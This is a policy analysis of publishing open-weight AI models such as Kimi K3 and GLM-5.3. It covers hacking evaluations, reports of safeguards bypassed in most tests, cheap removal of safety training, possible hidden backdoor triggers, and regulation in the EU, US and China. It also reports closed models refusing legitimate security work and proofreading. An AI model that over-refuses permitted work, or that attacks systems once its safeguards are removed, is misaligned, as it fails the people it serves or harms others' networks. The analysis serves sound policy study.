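In August Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay. During the two weeks, selected security partners tested the model under controlled conditions, which gave them a chance to find flaws and strengthen the safeguards. But Z.ai acknowledged that it would not control how people modified or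 used the model once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Casper and colleagues discuss a possible intermediate stage, in which the developer publishes some of a model's layers and keeps the rest on its servers. Users could not run the whole model on their own, and the developer could still cut them off. However, the constant exchange of data would slow the model, and researchers do not know how easily someone could reconstruct the missing layers of a large model.

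### What testers found about Kimi K3's safeguards

Moonshot began offering Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. Four days before the weights came out, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), released a joint assessment. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write programs that exploit security flaws or from attacking a simulated company network. K3 was less capable than the leading closed models, but an attacker would not have had to remove its safeguards before using it for this work.

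The assessment does not show whether K3's safeguards were worse than those of American models, because the testers had switched off the safeguards around the American models to measure their full ability.

An independent audit by Anzen Research found that K3's rates of misaligned behaviour differed several-fold between two of the auditors' configurations. Some of the refusals recorded in the audit came from the hosting provider's filters rather than from the model. Those filters do not come with the weights, so tests on a hosted copy can make a model look safer than it will be on a private machine.

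The speed of the joint assessment was new. A former US diplomat recalls in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI* that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. The Kimi K3 findings gave defenders a few days' warning, but Moonshot did not postpone releasing the weights, and neither institute had the authority to make it.

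### What platforms, hosts and licences can still limit

Once the weights are public, a model's size largely determines how much other companies can do. The table gives the minimum hardware for three open-weight models at 4 bits per parameter. The rents are based on H100 chips with 80 GB of memory, at $2.50 to $4 per chip per hour. *Fool's Gold* (2026), which proposes deception as a defence against people who remove safeguards, gives the parameter count for GLM-5.2.

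| Model | Parameters | Memory for the weights | Hardware | Rent for 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | One consumer graphics card | None, if the operator owns the card |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 377 GB | 5 H100s | $300 to $480 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 H100s | $1,080 to $1,728 |

A service with many users would need considerably more, but one criminal might not.

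Download platforms can make people register before they download a model, and can remove models that break their rules. These controls do little to contain Qwen3.6 27B. The compressed model takes 18 minutes to download over a home connection of 100 megabits per second, and anyone who has it can pass it on using a memory stick. Kimi K3 would take 31 hours and fill most of a large disk, so fewer people will keep a copy, but a single holder can upload it again. Platforms also have to find the models they want to remove, and Casper and colleagues cite Hugging Face's difficulty in reliably identifying those that violate its policies. Software that infers a model's ancestry from its weights could help, though Tse and colleagues caution that people can defeat such methods with some effort.

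Cloud hosts have much more influence over the use of Kimi K3 than of Qwen3.6 27B, because Kimi K3 needs 18 data-centre chips and few people own that many. A host could verify the identity of anyone who wants to rent 18 chips and keep a record for investigators. The threshold is hard to set, however. A check that starts at 18 chips would miss people running GLM-5.2, which needs five, while one that starts at five would cover many ordinary businesses and university groups. Neither check would affect someone who runs Qwen3.6 27B at home.

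An identity check shows a cloud company who its customer is, but not what the customer is running. It may deter a criminal who does not want to give a name, but not one who uses a stolen identity or finds a host that doesn't check. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those training large models that could assist cyberattacks. The reporting requirement would not have covered customers who only ran a finished model.

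Many users of very large models pay a host for each request instead of renting chips, as the attacker in Gambit's case did through OpenRouter, so a check on chip rental would miss them. Tse and colleagues therefore regard customer checks and monitoring, by platforms and by the companies that deploy models, as the main controls left after release. But any company with enough hardware can serve Kimi K3, so a customer rejected by one host can try another.

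**Licences** mostly influence companies that have something to lose. GLM-5.2's MIT licence sets almost no conditions. GLM-5.3's licence adds one, which noze's *GLM-5.3* describes. A business that sells others access to the model must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use if it and its affiliates have revenue of more than $10 billion over any twelve months. This covers the largest cloud companies, which have the hardware to serve a very large model and good reason to respect its licence, but exempts smaller hosts and people who run the model privately. Z.ai also published a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the MIT licence, without this condition. Tse and colleagues note that licence restrictions often disappear when somebody uploads a derivative, so the next person to download it may never see them.

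## Should the weights of the most capable models be released?

Hosts, platforms and licences have limited influence over a model once its weights are public, so the most important decision is whether to publish them. The argument over that decision intensified in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Moonshot announced the model on 16 July and put its weights on Hugging Face on 27 July, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026). The files came to 1.56 terabytes, Willison (2026) noted that day, and seven companies were already selling access through OpenRouter.

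Moonshot had a commercial reason to release its model's weights. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that the company stopped accepting new subscribers three days after the launch because it had run out of computing capacity. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explains in the article that open weights let a developer with few chips spread its model through other companies' machines while still selling its own service. According to Willison, the licence also requires a hosting business with revenue above $20 million over twelve months to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot.

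### How far behind the open models are

Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Developers choose which results to publish, so outside estimates are a better guide. Nathan Lambert's *Kimi K3*, in Interconnects, put the lag behind the best closed models at three to five months. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* put it at no less than four months and probably six.

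K3 was further behind in hacking. UK AISI and CAISI had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, the leading models managed to run their own code on the target, the most serious outcome, in 20 cases on average, while K3 did so in none.

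Researchers express an open model's lag in months by finding a closed model that scored about the same and counting back to its release. For example, AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on short hacking tasks. On simulated networks, it only matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The research group Epoch AI collects its own estimates in *Open-weight models*.

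| Estimate | Date | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, for DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | Several subjects | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, average for leading open-weight models | May 2026 | A combined index of benchmarks | 4 months |
| AISI, for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, for GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The October figure is the most recent and concerns the ability that worries governments most. Epoch AI's general figure of four months predates K3. The measured lag also depends on the tests used. An earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, possibly because developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen.

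A lag in months is also an imperfect measure of how much less capable open models are than closed ones. Mowshowitz remarks that "the months are denser now", meaning that closed models improve more each month than they used to. The estimates compare only released models, and the companies that build closed models have stronger ones in-house.

### The case for holding weights back

Developers cannot take back a model's weights once they have published them, and AISI calls the result "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" when the model has dangerous abilities. AISI does not conclude that open releases should stop, but advocates of restriction say they should for the most capable models, because people could remove a dangerous model's safeguards and copies would remain available even if the developer later withdrew it.

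Anthropic's researchers made this case against Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in September. Z.ai had protected the model by screening requests, monitoring its work and training it to reject malicious tasks, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Of these protections, only the trained refusals are part of the weights. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They conclude that the release significantly increased what malicious actors can do, but concede that defenders can benefit too.

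Anthropic competes with Z.ai for customers, and advocates of openness also have commercial interests. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, names Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as the leading advocate for more American open models. Nvidia sells chips for running such models.

### The case for publishing them

Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for open models is that they help prevent a mass concentration of power. If only a few companies have capable models, those companies decide who can use them, for what purposes and at what price. Lambert adds that any single company is likely to have trouble controlling such an important technology safely, so more people should have a say in how it develops.

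Users also gain independence because, as AISI notes, the provider cannot change or retire the model they use. Anthropic's customers lacked this protection when the company withdrew Fable 5 in June. Some safety research, including part of the work of AISI's Model Transparency team, also requires direct access to the weights.

This independence covers only the version a user has already downloaded. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* points out that a company that builds on open-weight models needs each new release to keep up with its competitors. Alibaba's Qwen models were the basis of 1% of new open-model adaptations in January 2024 and 69% by February 2026. A firm that avoids dependence on OpenAI may therefore come to depend on Alibaba's willingness to keep publishing. Users also cannot establish from the weights alone that a model is safe to rely on. Someone could have trained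 it to misbehave only in response to a particular trigger, which ordinary testing might never include. Sequoia does not allege that any Chinese model has such a trigger.

### Willison's argument from the Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 after closed models' filters blocked its investigation. In *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) argues from this case that attackers can choose a model without restrictions, while defenders who use the leading commercial services have to accept the provider's limits. He fears that limits meant to make people safer are having the opposite effect. Fable 5 would not even proofread his article. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes another team that met refusals when it asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for help with security work.

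These cases are good evidence that filters obstruct legitimate security work. They are weaker evidence that developers must publish their weights, because a developer can instead exempt defenders it has vetted from the filters, as OpenAI later did for Hugging Face. However, a small organisation unknown to AI companies is unlikely to get an exemption, but could download an open-weight model without permission. The attackers in this case were closed models whose developer had switched off the filters, so the episode does not show that open weights help attackers.

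### Ball's claim that open weights slow investment

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now heads strategic futures at OpenAI, objected on economic grounds the day after K3's announcement. In a post that onusoz (2026) reproduces, he called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they deter further capital spending on AI. He also thought a world dominated by such models could well end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as public infrastructure.

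Lambert rejects the word "communism" but agrees that open models reduce investment. In his account, a strong model that anyone can host lowers the prices closed developers can charge. That leaves them less profit to spend on the next model, and investors provide less money because they expect lower profits. Lambert welcomes this because slower progress at the frontier would give people more time to deal with new abilities, while cheaper models would spread existing ones through the economy.

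*Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) disputes the economic case against release. Linux is free and replicates many functions of Windows and macOS, yet companies built Android and much of the cloud business on it by finding other things to sell. Stout argues that free models are little threat to the best paid models if customers keep paying for them, and that customers switching to free models would be ordinary competition. He also notes that private contributors supply open-source software as a public good without the state.

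The Linux example is a better response to Ball's prediction about the state than to his claim about investment. It shows that money can move to neighbouring products, but Ball was concerned about spending on the frontier models themselves. There is some evidence of pressure on prices. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated a cost of $6.12 per task for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for Opus 4.6. Fortune (2026) reported in July that businesses were increasingly questioning what they paid Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither Ball nor his critics give a figure for investment that a developer has lost or cancelled because of an open-weight release. Even if Ball is right, his claim is not a reason to oppose release for someone who thinks frontier development is moving too fast.

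### Release on conditions

A third group would allow publication when tests show that a model's added risk is acceptable, or after defenders have had time to prepare. Lambert also belongs to this group, although he defends open models. He thinks it is much safer if the best models are available only in controlled form for several months before similar models are openly released. He thinks that publishing a model as far ahead of the rest as Claude Mythos Preview was in April would carry serious risks, though by July he expected releasing it to cause relatively minor harm. He wants evaluators who are independent of the companies with the most money at stake.

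Delaying the release of a capable model's weights can give defenders time to find and fix vulnerabilities. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. By the end of August, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which the researchers consider similarly strong at building complete attacks. Defenders therefore had a head start of more than four months, but the 10,000 figure counts vulnerabilities found, and each remains dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix.

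Z.ai's safety delay accounted for only two weeks of that time. For the rest, Z.ai had not yet built a model as capable as Mythos Preview. If open-weight developers catch up, defenders will have only as much time as those developers choose, or are required, to give them.

### Marginal risk, worked through for Kimi K3

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what is already possible with existing models and tools. The simulated network from the joint British and American tests gives a rough way to estimate the added ability, which is one part of that risk:

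added steps = steps with K3 available − steps with the best model the attacker could already use

| What the attacker could use before | Steps before | Steps after K3's release | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading closed model with its safeguards off | 28.5 | 28.5 | 0 |
| Open-weight models only, the best of which was GLM-5.2 | 11 | 17 | 6 |

An attacker who can use the closed model freely (first row) would go on using it and gains nothing from K3. But UK AISI and CAISI had switched off the American models' safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do. For an attacker whom the closed models refuse (second row), only six of K3's 17 steps are new, because anyone could already download GLM-5.2. The argument that K3 adds no risk because better models exist assumes that attackers can use those models freely.

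The average does not show that K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, compared with six or seven in ten for the best closed models. The test network had no defenders, and actions that would have set off an alarm had no consequences. To estimate the added risk from the added steps, one would need to know how many attackers are in each row and how many real networks are as weakly defended, and nobody has good figures for either.

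Ball said he might accept K3's level of marginal risk. He thought open-weight models this capable make the world slightly more dangerous, but that stronger ones would eventually make it noticeably more dangerous.

Under a rule based only on marginal risk, regulators could miss that change. Suppose they allowed any release that got at most six steps further than the best existing open-weight model. K3 would pass with 17 steps. The next three releases could reach 23, 29 and all 32 steps, and each would pass because the previous one had raised the baseline. A fixed limit on total ability would prevent this, but it would also have to apply to developers elsewhere, or their releases would still raise the baseline.

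### Do open models add risk beyond closed ones?

Criminals misuse closed models too. A threat report from Anthropic (2026) describes abuse of its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models between December 2025 and August 2026. Account checks can also fail on a large scale. Stout cites Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

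Anthropic could report these numbers because the requests had passed through its servers. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the risk of discovery had held attackers back, because using a leading model meant exposing their techniques and targets to a company that might later investigate. In his view, GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model widely considered good enough at long tasks to let them avoid that exposure.

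The argument is plausible, but the known cases only partly support it. The attacker Gambit investigated ran several open-weight models through a paid service and also used Claude, so the risk of discovery did not deter him. A more careful attacker who ran GLM-5.2 on private machines would be much less likely to appear in anyone's records.

The same difficulty affects the best evidence on the other side. Blanco's *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (2026) reports Lambert's observation on 6 October that no serious attack had been publicly attributed to GLM-5.3, more than a month after Z.ai published it. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It counts against predictions of an immediate wave of damage. But investigators often cannot tell for certain which model an attacker used, as in the Cairn campaign, and a month is a short time to discover a break-in,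 investigate it and publish the result.

Better evidence would come from comparing similar attacks that used different models. Companies that host open-weight models could help by publishing misuse reports like Anthropic's, though these would not cover misuse of models run on private machines.

danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, argues that the debate is about the wrong models. He works for a company that serves open-weight models, which he discloses. He thinks the greatest danger comes from the much stronger models that leading companies use internally to speed up their own research, and that the remedy is to stop frontier development, which does not require a ban on open weights. The summer's incidents give this some support, because most of the agents that broke into other organisations ran on closed models under test. They do not make a released model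 any safer.

### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

Defenders can use a capable model to find flaws before attackers do, and a single repair can protect every user of a program. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Stout says that a $200-a-month subscription is too expensive a way to protect billions of devices, but that small open models running locally might check messages for fraud or review logs.

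Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI thinks Delangue's claim is overstated. He points out that a ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change tactics within a week. He argues that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

Epoch AI's October experiment with the Firefox browser bears on this disagreement. Firefox's developers publish corrected code before the update reaches users, and the correction can reveal the flaw. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned such corrections into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks would have needed only one click from a victim. Although the developers had already found and corrected the flaws, users who had not yet received the update were still exposed.

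The balance therefore depends heavily on how quickly users install fixes. A company that updates its servers within hours benefits from every flaw that a model finds. A hospital that has to test each update on its medical equipment may be worse off, because attackers can now exploit a flaw sooner after its fix is published. Models could shorten the hospital's delay by helping with the testing, but the Firefox experiment did not examine that.

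The 10,000 flaws found with Mythos Preview and the six Firefox attacks don't show whether defenders or attackers gain more overall. Selected partners found the flaws using a closed model, and the researchers behind the Firefox attacks didn't use them on anyone. The missing evidence is a record of how many flaws people have repaired or exploited with the help of open-weight models, and how long each repair or exploit took.

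### Does one country's restraint change what is available?

In June, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued that open-weight models had caught up with closed ones, so restricting a single American model no longer kept its abilities from malicious users. SecureWorld's *Alert* pointed to tests in which GLM-5.2 found flaws about as well as Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. But finding a flaw is easier than building an attack that uses it, and CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest American closed models. Uren's conclusion was premature for complete attacks, though GLM-5.3 had removed much of the difference by the end of August. Anthropic's restriction delayed the spread of these abilities but did not prevent it.

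If American developers stopped publishing weights, the strongest open-weight models would still be available. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, observes that most capable open-weight models, including K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8, are Chinese. He wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority instead of leaving the field to China. Safer American models could give users more choice, but the Chinese models would remain available, and an attacker could pick the model with the weakest safeguards. The American models would also need safeguards that survive further training, which developers have not yet achieved reliably.

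American companies may have more influence through their closed models if Chinese developers are learning from them by distillation. According to Stout, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Fable on an industrial scale to build K3. Ball and Lambert doubt that distillation explains K3's performance. Fable 5 is also unlikely to be the source of most of K3's ability, because it had been publicly available for only about three weeks in total before Moonshot's announcement. Nobody outside Moonshot knows how much worse its models would be without the outputs of American models, so it is unclear how far stricter account checks would lengthen the lag.

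Restraint by Chinese developers would make a larger difference to future releases. If they stopped publishing weights, the best new open-weight models would probably be weaker for a while, although existing copies of K3 and GLM-5.3 would remain. Lambert considered Inkling, a new open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines, strong but not in K3's class.

China has not settled on a policy. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for openness in AI, but also for security and control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against reading his call for openness as a decision to publish regardless of risk, since Chinese policy routinely demands both development and security. Sequoia Capital cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have discussed limiting overseas access to advanced models, including unreleased ones. But in July Alibaba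 announced open weights for its 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen 3.8. It had previously kept its largest models on its own cloud service.

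## What do governments require of open-weight releases?

As of December 2026, the European Union has the most detailed binding rules on publishing a capable model's weights. China has required companies to register some releases since 16 October and is preparing new export rules. The United States has no federal rule against publishing or downloading weights, but California requires the largest developers to disclose safety information when they release a model, and New York will do so from January. Most of these rules apply to the developer at or before release, and regulators have much less influence once copies have spread.

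### The European exemption for open-source models

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The provider is usually the developer that puts a model on the European market, including by offering it as a free download. Providers must keep technical documentation for regulators, tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training material.

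Article 53 waives the first two duties for open-source models, and Article 54 waives a foreign provider's duty to appoint a representative in the EU. To qualify, the developer must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it, and must publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary, since people can learn little from the weights about what a model was trained on.

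Many models that people call open would not qualify under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines. The guidelines exclude licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, restrict use above a certain number of users, or require a separate commercial licence for particular uses. Kimi K3's licence probably fails this test because it requires large hosting businesses to negotiate their own agreement with Moonshot. GLM-5.3's licence may also fail because it requires very large companies to pass a security review by Z.ai. GLM-5.2's MIT licence has no such condition.

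A model also loses the exemption if it poses "systemic risk" under the Act. Any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations is presumed to pose this risk, and the Commission can designate smaller models. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model (including by simulated attack), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

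The reasoning is that openness can replace documentation but not safety measures. Published weights let outsiders study a model, which is much of what the documentation is for, but they do not make the model less dangerous. The Act's preamble adds that compliance measures may be harder to apply after an open release, so the Commission especially wants early notice of one. Some of the duties still suit open weights poorly. A developer can test a model before publishing it but cannot reduce the risks from copies it cannot reach, and protecting weights from theft achieves little once anyone can download them.

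The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, and order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, a deadline that applies to DeepSeek-R1 but not Kimi K3. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, mainly concerned delays to the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses such as screening job applicants. It did not propose changing the open-source exemption or delaying enforcement against model providers.

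### When someone who modifies a model becomes its provider

Thousands of people publish modified versions of open-weight models, and the Commission did not want to treat each of these people as a new provider. Its guidelines set an indicative threshold of one third of the computing used to train the original model. Anyone whose modification uses more than that becomes a provider.

A common approximation gives the amount of computing:

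operations ≈ 6 × parameters used for each token × tokens of training text

Suppose a developer trains a model on 40 trillion tokens, using 50 billion of its parameters for each token. That takes 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the limit for presumed systemic risk. A start-up that fine-tunes the model would have to use more than a third as many operations, or 4 × 10²⁴, to become a provider. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens takes 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁹ = 3 × 10²⁰ operations, about 13,000 times too few.

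The difference in cost is just as large. An H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the start-up needs roughly 208 chip-hours. At the $2.50 to $4 an hour used earlier, that costs $520 to $830, while reaching the threshold would cost $7 million to $11 million.

The threshold spares small companies from duties they could not carry out, but it is a poor measure of danger. Someone can remove the safety training from a systemic-risk model using far less computing than the threshold, then publish the result. That person has none of the provider's duties, even though the modified model may be much more dangerous than the original. The Commission can revise the figure, since it is only guidance, but any threshold based on computing will tend to miss important changes that require little of it.

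### What Washington considered after Kimi K3

*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes two measures the Trump administration was reportedly weighing after Moonshot released Kimi K3. One would have put Moonshot on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. The other was an executive order making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said sanctions were "on the table". Just Security lists further ideas from the same weeks, including a national emergency declaration to restrict transactions involving Chinese models, a ban on their use in government systems, and warning letters from financial regulators.

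Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations quickly signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Anthropic did not sign. It said it opposed a blanket ban on open-weight models but wanted safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and policies to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models.

No ban followed. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List over distillation. It describes a narrower response of procurement bans, technical defences against distillation and support for American open models. In August, CEPA had judged that opponents of restrictions seemed to be winning, and noted that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was reportedly considering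 ways to encourage American laboratories to publish models.

### Why American law has little hold on published weights

American export controls govern what leaves the country or reaches foreigners, but the models that worried officials came from abroad. Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would have limited what it could buy from American suppliers, but Americans could still have downloaded its Kimi K3 model. The controls also generally do not cover technology that is already public, which largely excludes American models once they are published.

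The US government came closest to directly controlling weights with the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, issued in January 2025. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that the rule would have required a licence to export the weights of advanced closed models anywhere in the world, but did not restrict published weights. The government withdrew the rule two days before it was due to take effect and has not replaced it. The directive that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June worked because Anthropic still held the weights.

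Emergency powers are a doubtful alternative. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets a president block many foreign transactions, but it exempts the import of "information or informational materials". In 2020, federal judges relied partly on that exemption to block the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. A developer or user could argue that model weights also count as information. A ban on downloads would raise free-speech objections too, and Sharma thinks it may not be lawful.

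Just Security's preferred remedy for alleged copying is for a company whose model was distilled to complain to the International Trade Commission, which can keep infringing goods out of the country. But in 2015, in a case about digital models of teeth, a federal appeals court held that the commission's power covers only physical articles, not data sent electronically. The ruling suggests that the commission could not stop people from downloading a model, though it might stop a shipment of disks.

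The government has much firmer authority over what it buys. According to Sharma, every restriction Congress has enacted works through government purchasing. The annual defence bill of December 2025, for instance, ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. Such restrictions can keep a model out of government offices and influence contractors, but they don't affect private companies that do no business with the government.

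### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. It has no open-source exemption, and its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available to others for copying or modification, so publishing weights counts as deployment.

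A developer above the threshold must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, including the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and summarise those assessments in the transparency report. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law does not forbid releasing a model on the basis that it is dangerous. The framework's security requirement covers only unreleased weights, so it stops applying once a developer publishes them.

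New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have seriously constrained open-weight developers, because they cannot add missing safeguards to copies of a model after release. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law, which relies on disclosure. The two laws differ mainly in details such as how quickly a developer must report an incident.

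Neither law's coverage depends on where a developer is based, but a state would find it hard to collect a penalty from a company with no office or customers there. Both laws also leave out most people who modify models. SB 53 counts a company as a frontier developer only if the company itself has used, or plans to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold.

### China's registration before export

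Before offering a model to the Chinese public, a company must submit it to the Cyberspace Administration and show that it meets the state's content controls, according to Just Security. The rule applies to services inside China, so it does not stop a company from uploading the same model's weights to a foreign platform.

In July, Chinese officials discussed restricting overseas access to the country's top AI models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai had attended meetings about new export limits and tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, citing two people involved, reported that the talks covered limits on foreign users' downloads of weights, but that foreign customers would still have been able to use the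 models as a service. In effect, China's best open models would have become closed models for the rest of the world. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, and Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights later that month.

Meanwhile, Chinese legal scholars were proposing a graded system. Cheung and Wang describe a scheme that Chen Bing of Nankai University presented at a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May. Developers could publish basic models after filing with a regulator. Frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls, and developers would in principle not publish models that bear on national security. Huang Li wants a list of models that nobody may publish, including any whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Read literally, the criterion about finding flaws would cover most capable coding models.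 By late July, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV was explaining the graded approach to the public.

The first legal measure came on 16 October. China's commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), and the science ministry published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies, in areas such as large models, agents and computing clusters, to the list of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. The public could comment until 15 November. The ministries also introduced a temporary rule that took effect immediately and lasts until the final list takes effect. Before exporting any technology on the draft list, a company must register the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price. Exporting includes licensing technology for use abroad, transferring ownership and letting a foreign owner take control.

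A ministry spokesperson explained the draft in an interview, 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The answers favour open release more than the July reports had suggested:

- Publishing restricted AI technology as open source would qualify for automatic licensing, so a company could in practice export as soon as it had filed.
- Installing a restricted model on a customer's machines abroad would count as an export, though a company using its own overseas cloud could get automatic licensing.
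- Selling access through an API, an app or other online software would fall outside the controls.
- The controls would not apply to technology that is already public because somebody has published it.

The draft's exceptions could matter more than its general rule. It would ban exports of AI-driven technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. A strong general-purpose model such as GLM-5.3 can do some of both, so its treatment would depend largely on how officials classify it. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that China would also ban exports of large models trained on "core data", a legal category for the data most sensitive to the state, and restrict those trained on less sensitive "important data".

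In the same article, The Next Web cites a post by the CCTV account, which it could not verify, stating that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and obtained the right to publish and license their models abroad. If the post is accurate, officials are requiring registration for public releases and had approved at least two within a week of announcing the rule. The registration form suits a sale better than a public release, because a developer that uploads weights for everyone has no particular recipient or country to name.

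The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. This announcement does not yet create any duties for developers.

Several arguments explain why Beijing has so far allowed the release of strong open-weight models. An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that releasing the weights changes little, because few people have enough computing power to threaten China with such a model, and the United States, which has enough, already has better models. This argument is persuasive for rival states but not for criminals, as the cheap Cairn campaign showed. Webster suggests that officials may also expect American laboratories, which are some months ahead, to encounter new dangers first, leaving China time to stop a similar release. He thinks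 a demonstration of AI-assisted pathogen design, or a cyber disaster traced to a Chinese model, could change their minds.

### One model under three sets of rules

Suppose a company in Shanghai trained the model from the earlier calculation, using 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The company uploads the weights to Hugging Face under a licence like Kimi K3's. A start-up in Lisbon fine-tunes the model on a billion tokens, publishes the fine-tuned model, and uses it in a chatbot for European shops. A private person downloads the fine-tuned model and runs it at home. The table leaves out criminal law, which applies to all of them.

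| | Company in Shanghai | Start-up in Lisbon | Private person |
|---|---|---|---|
| **European Union** | All the duties for a systemic-risk model, and a representative in the EU | No duties as a model provider, but the chatbot must tell shoppers that it is an AI | None |
| **United States** | None at federal level; too small for California's law | None | None |
| **China** | Registration before publishing, if the model contains listed technology | None | None |

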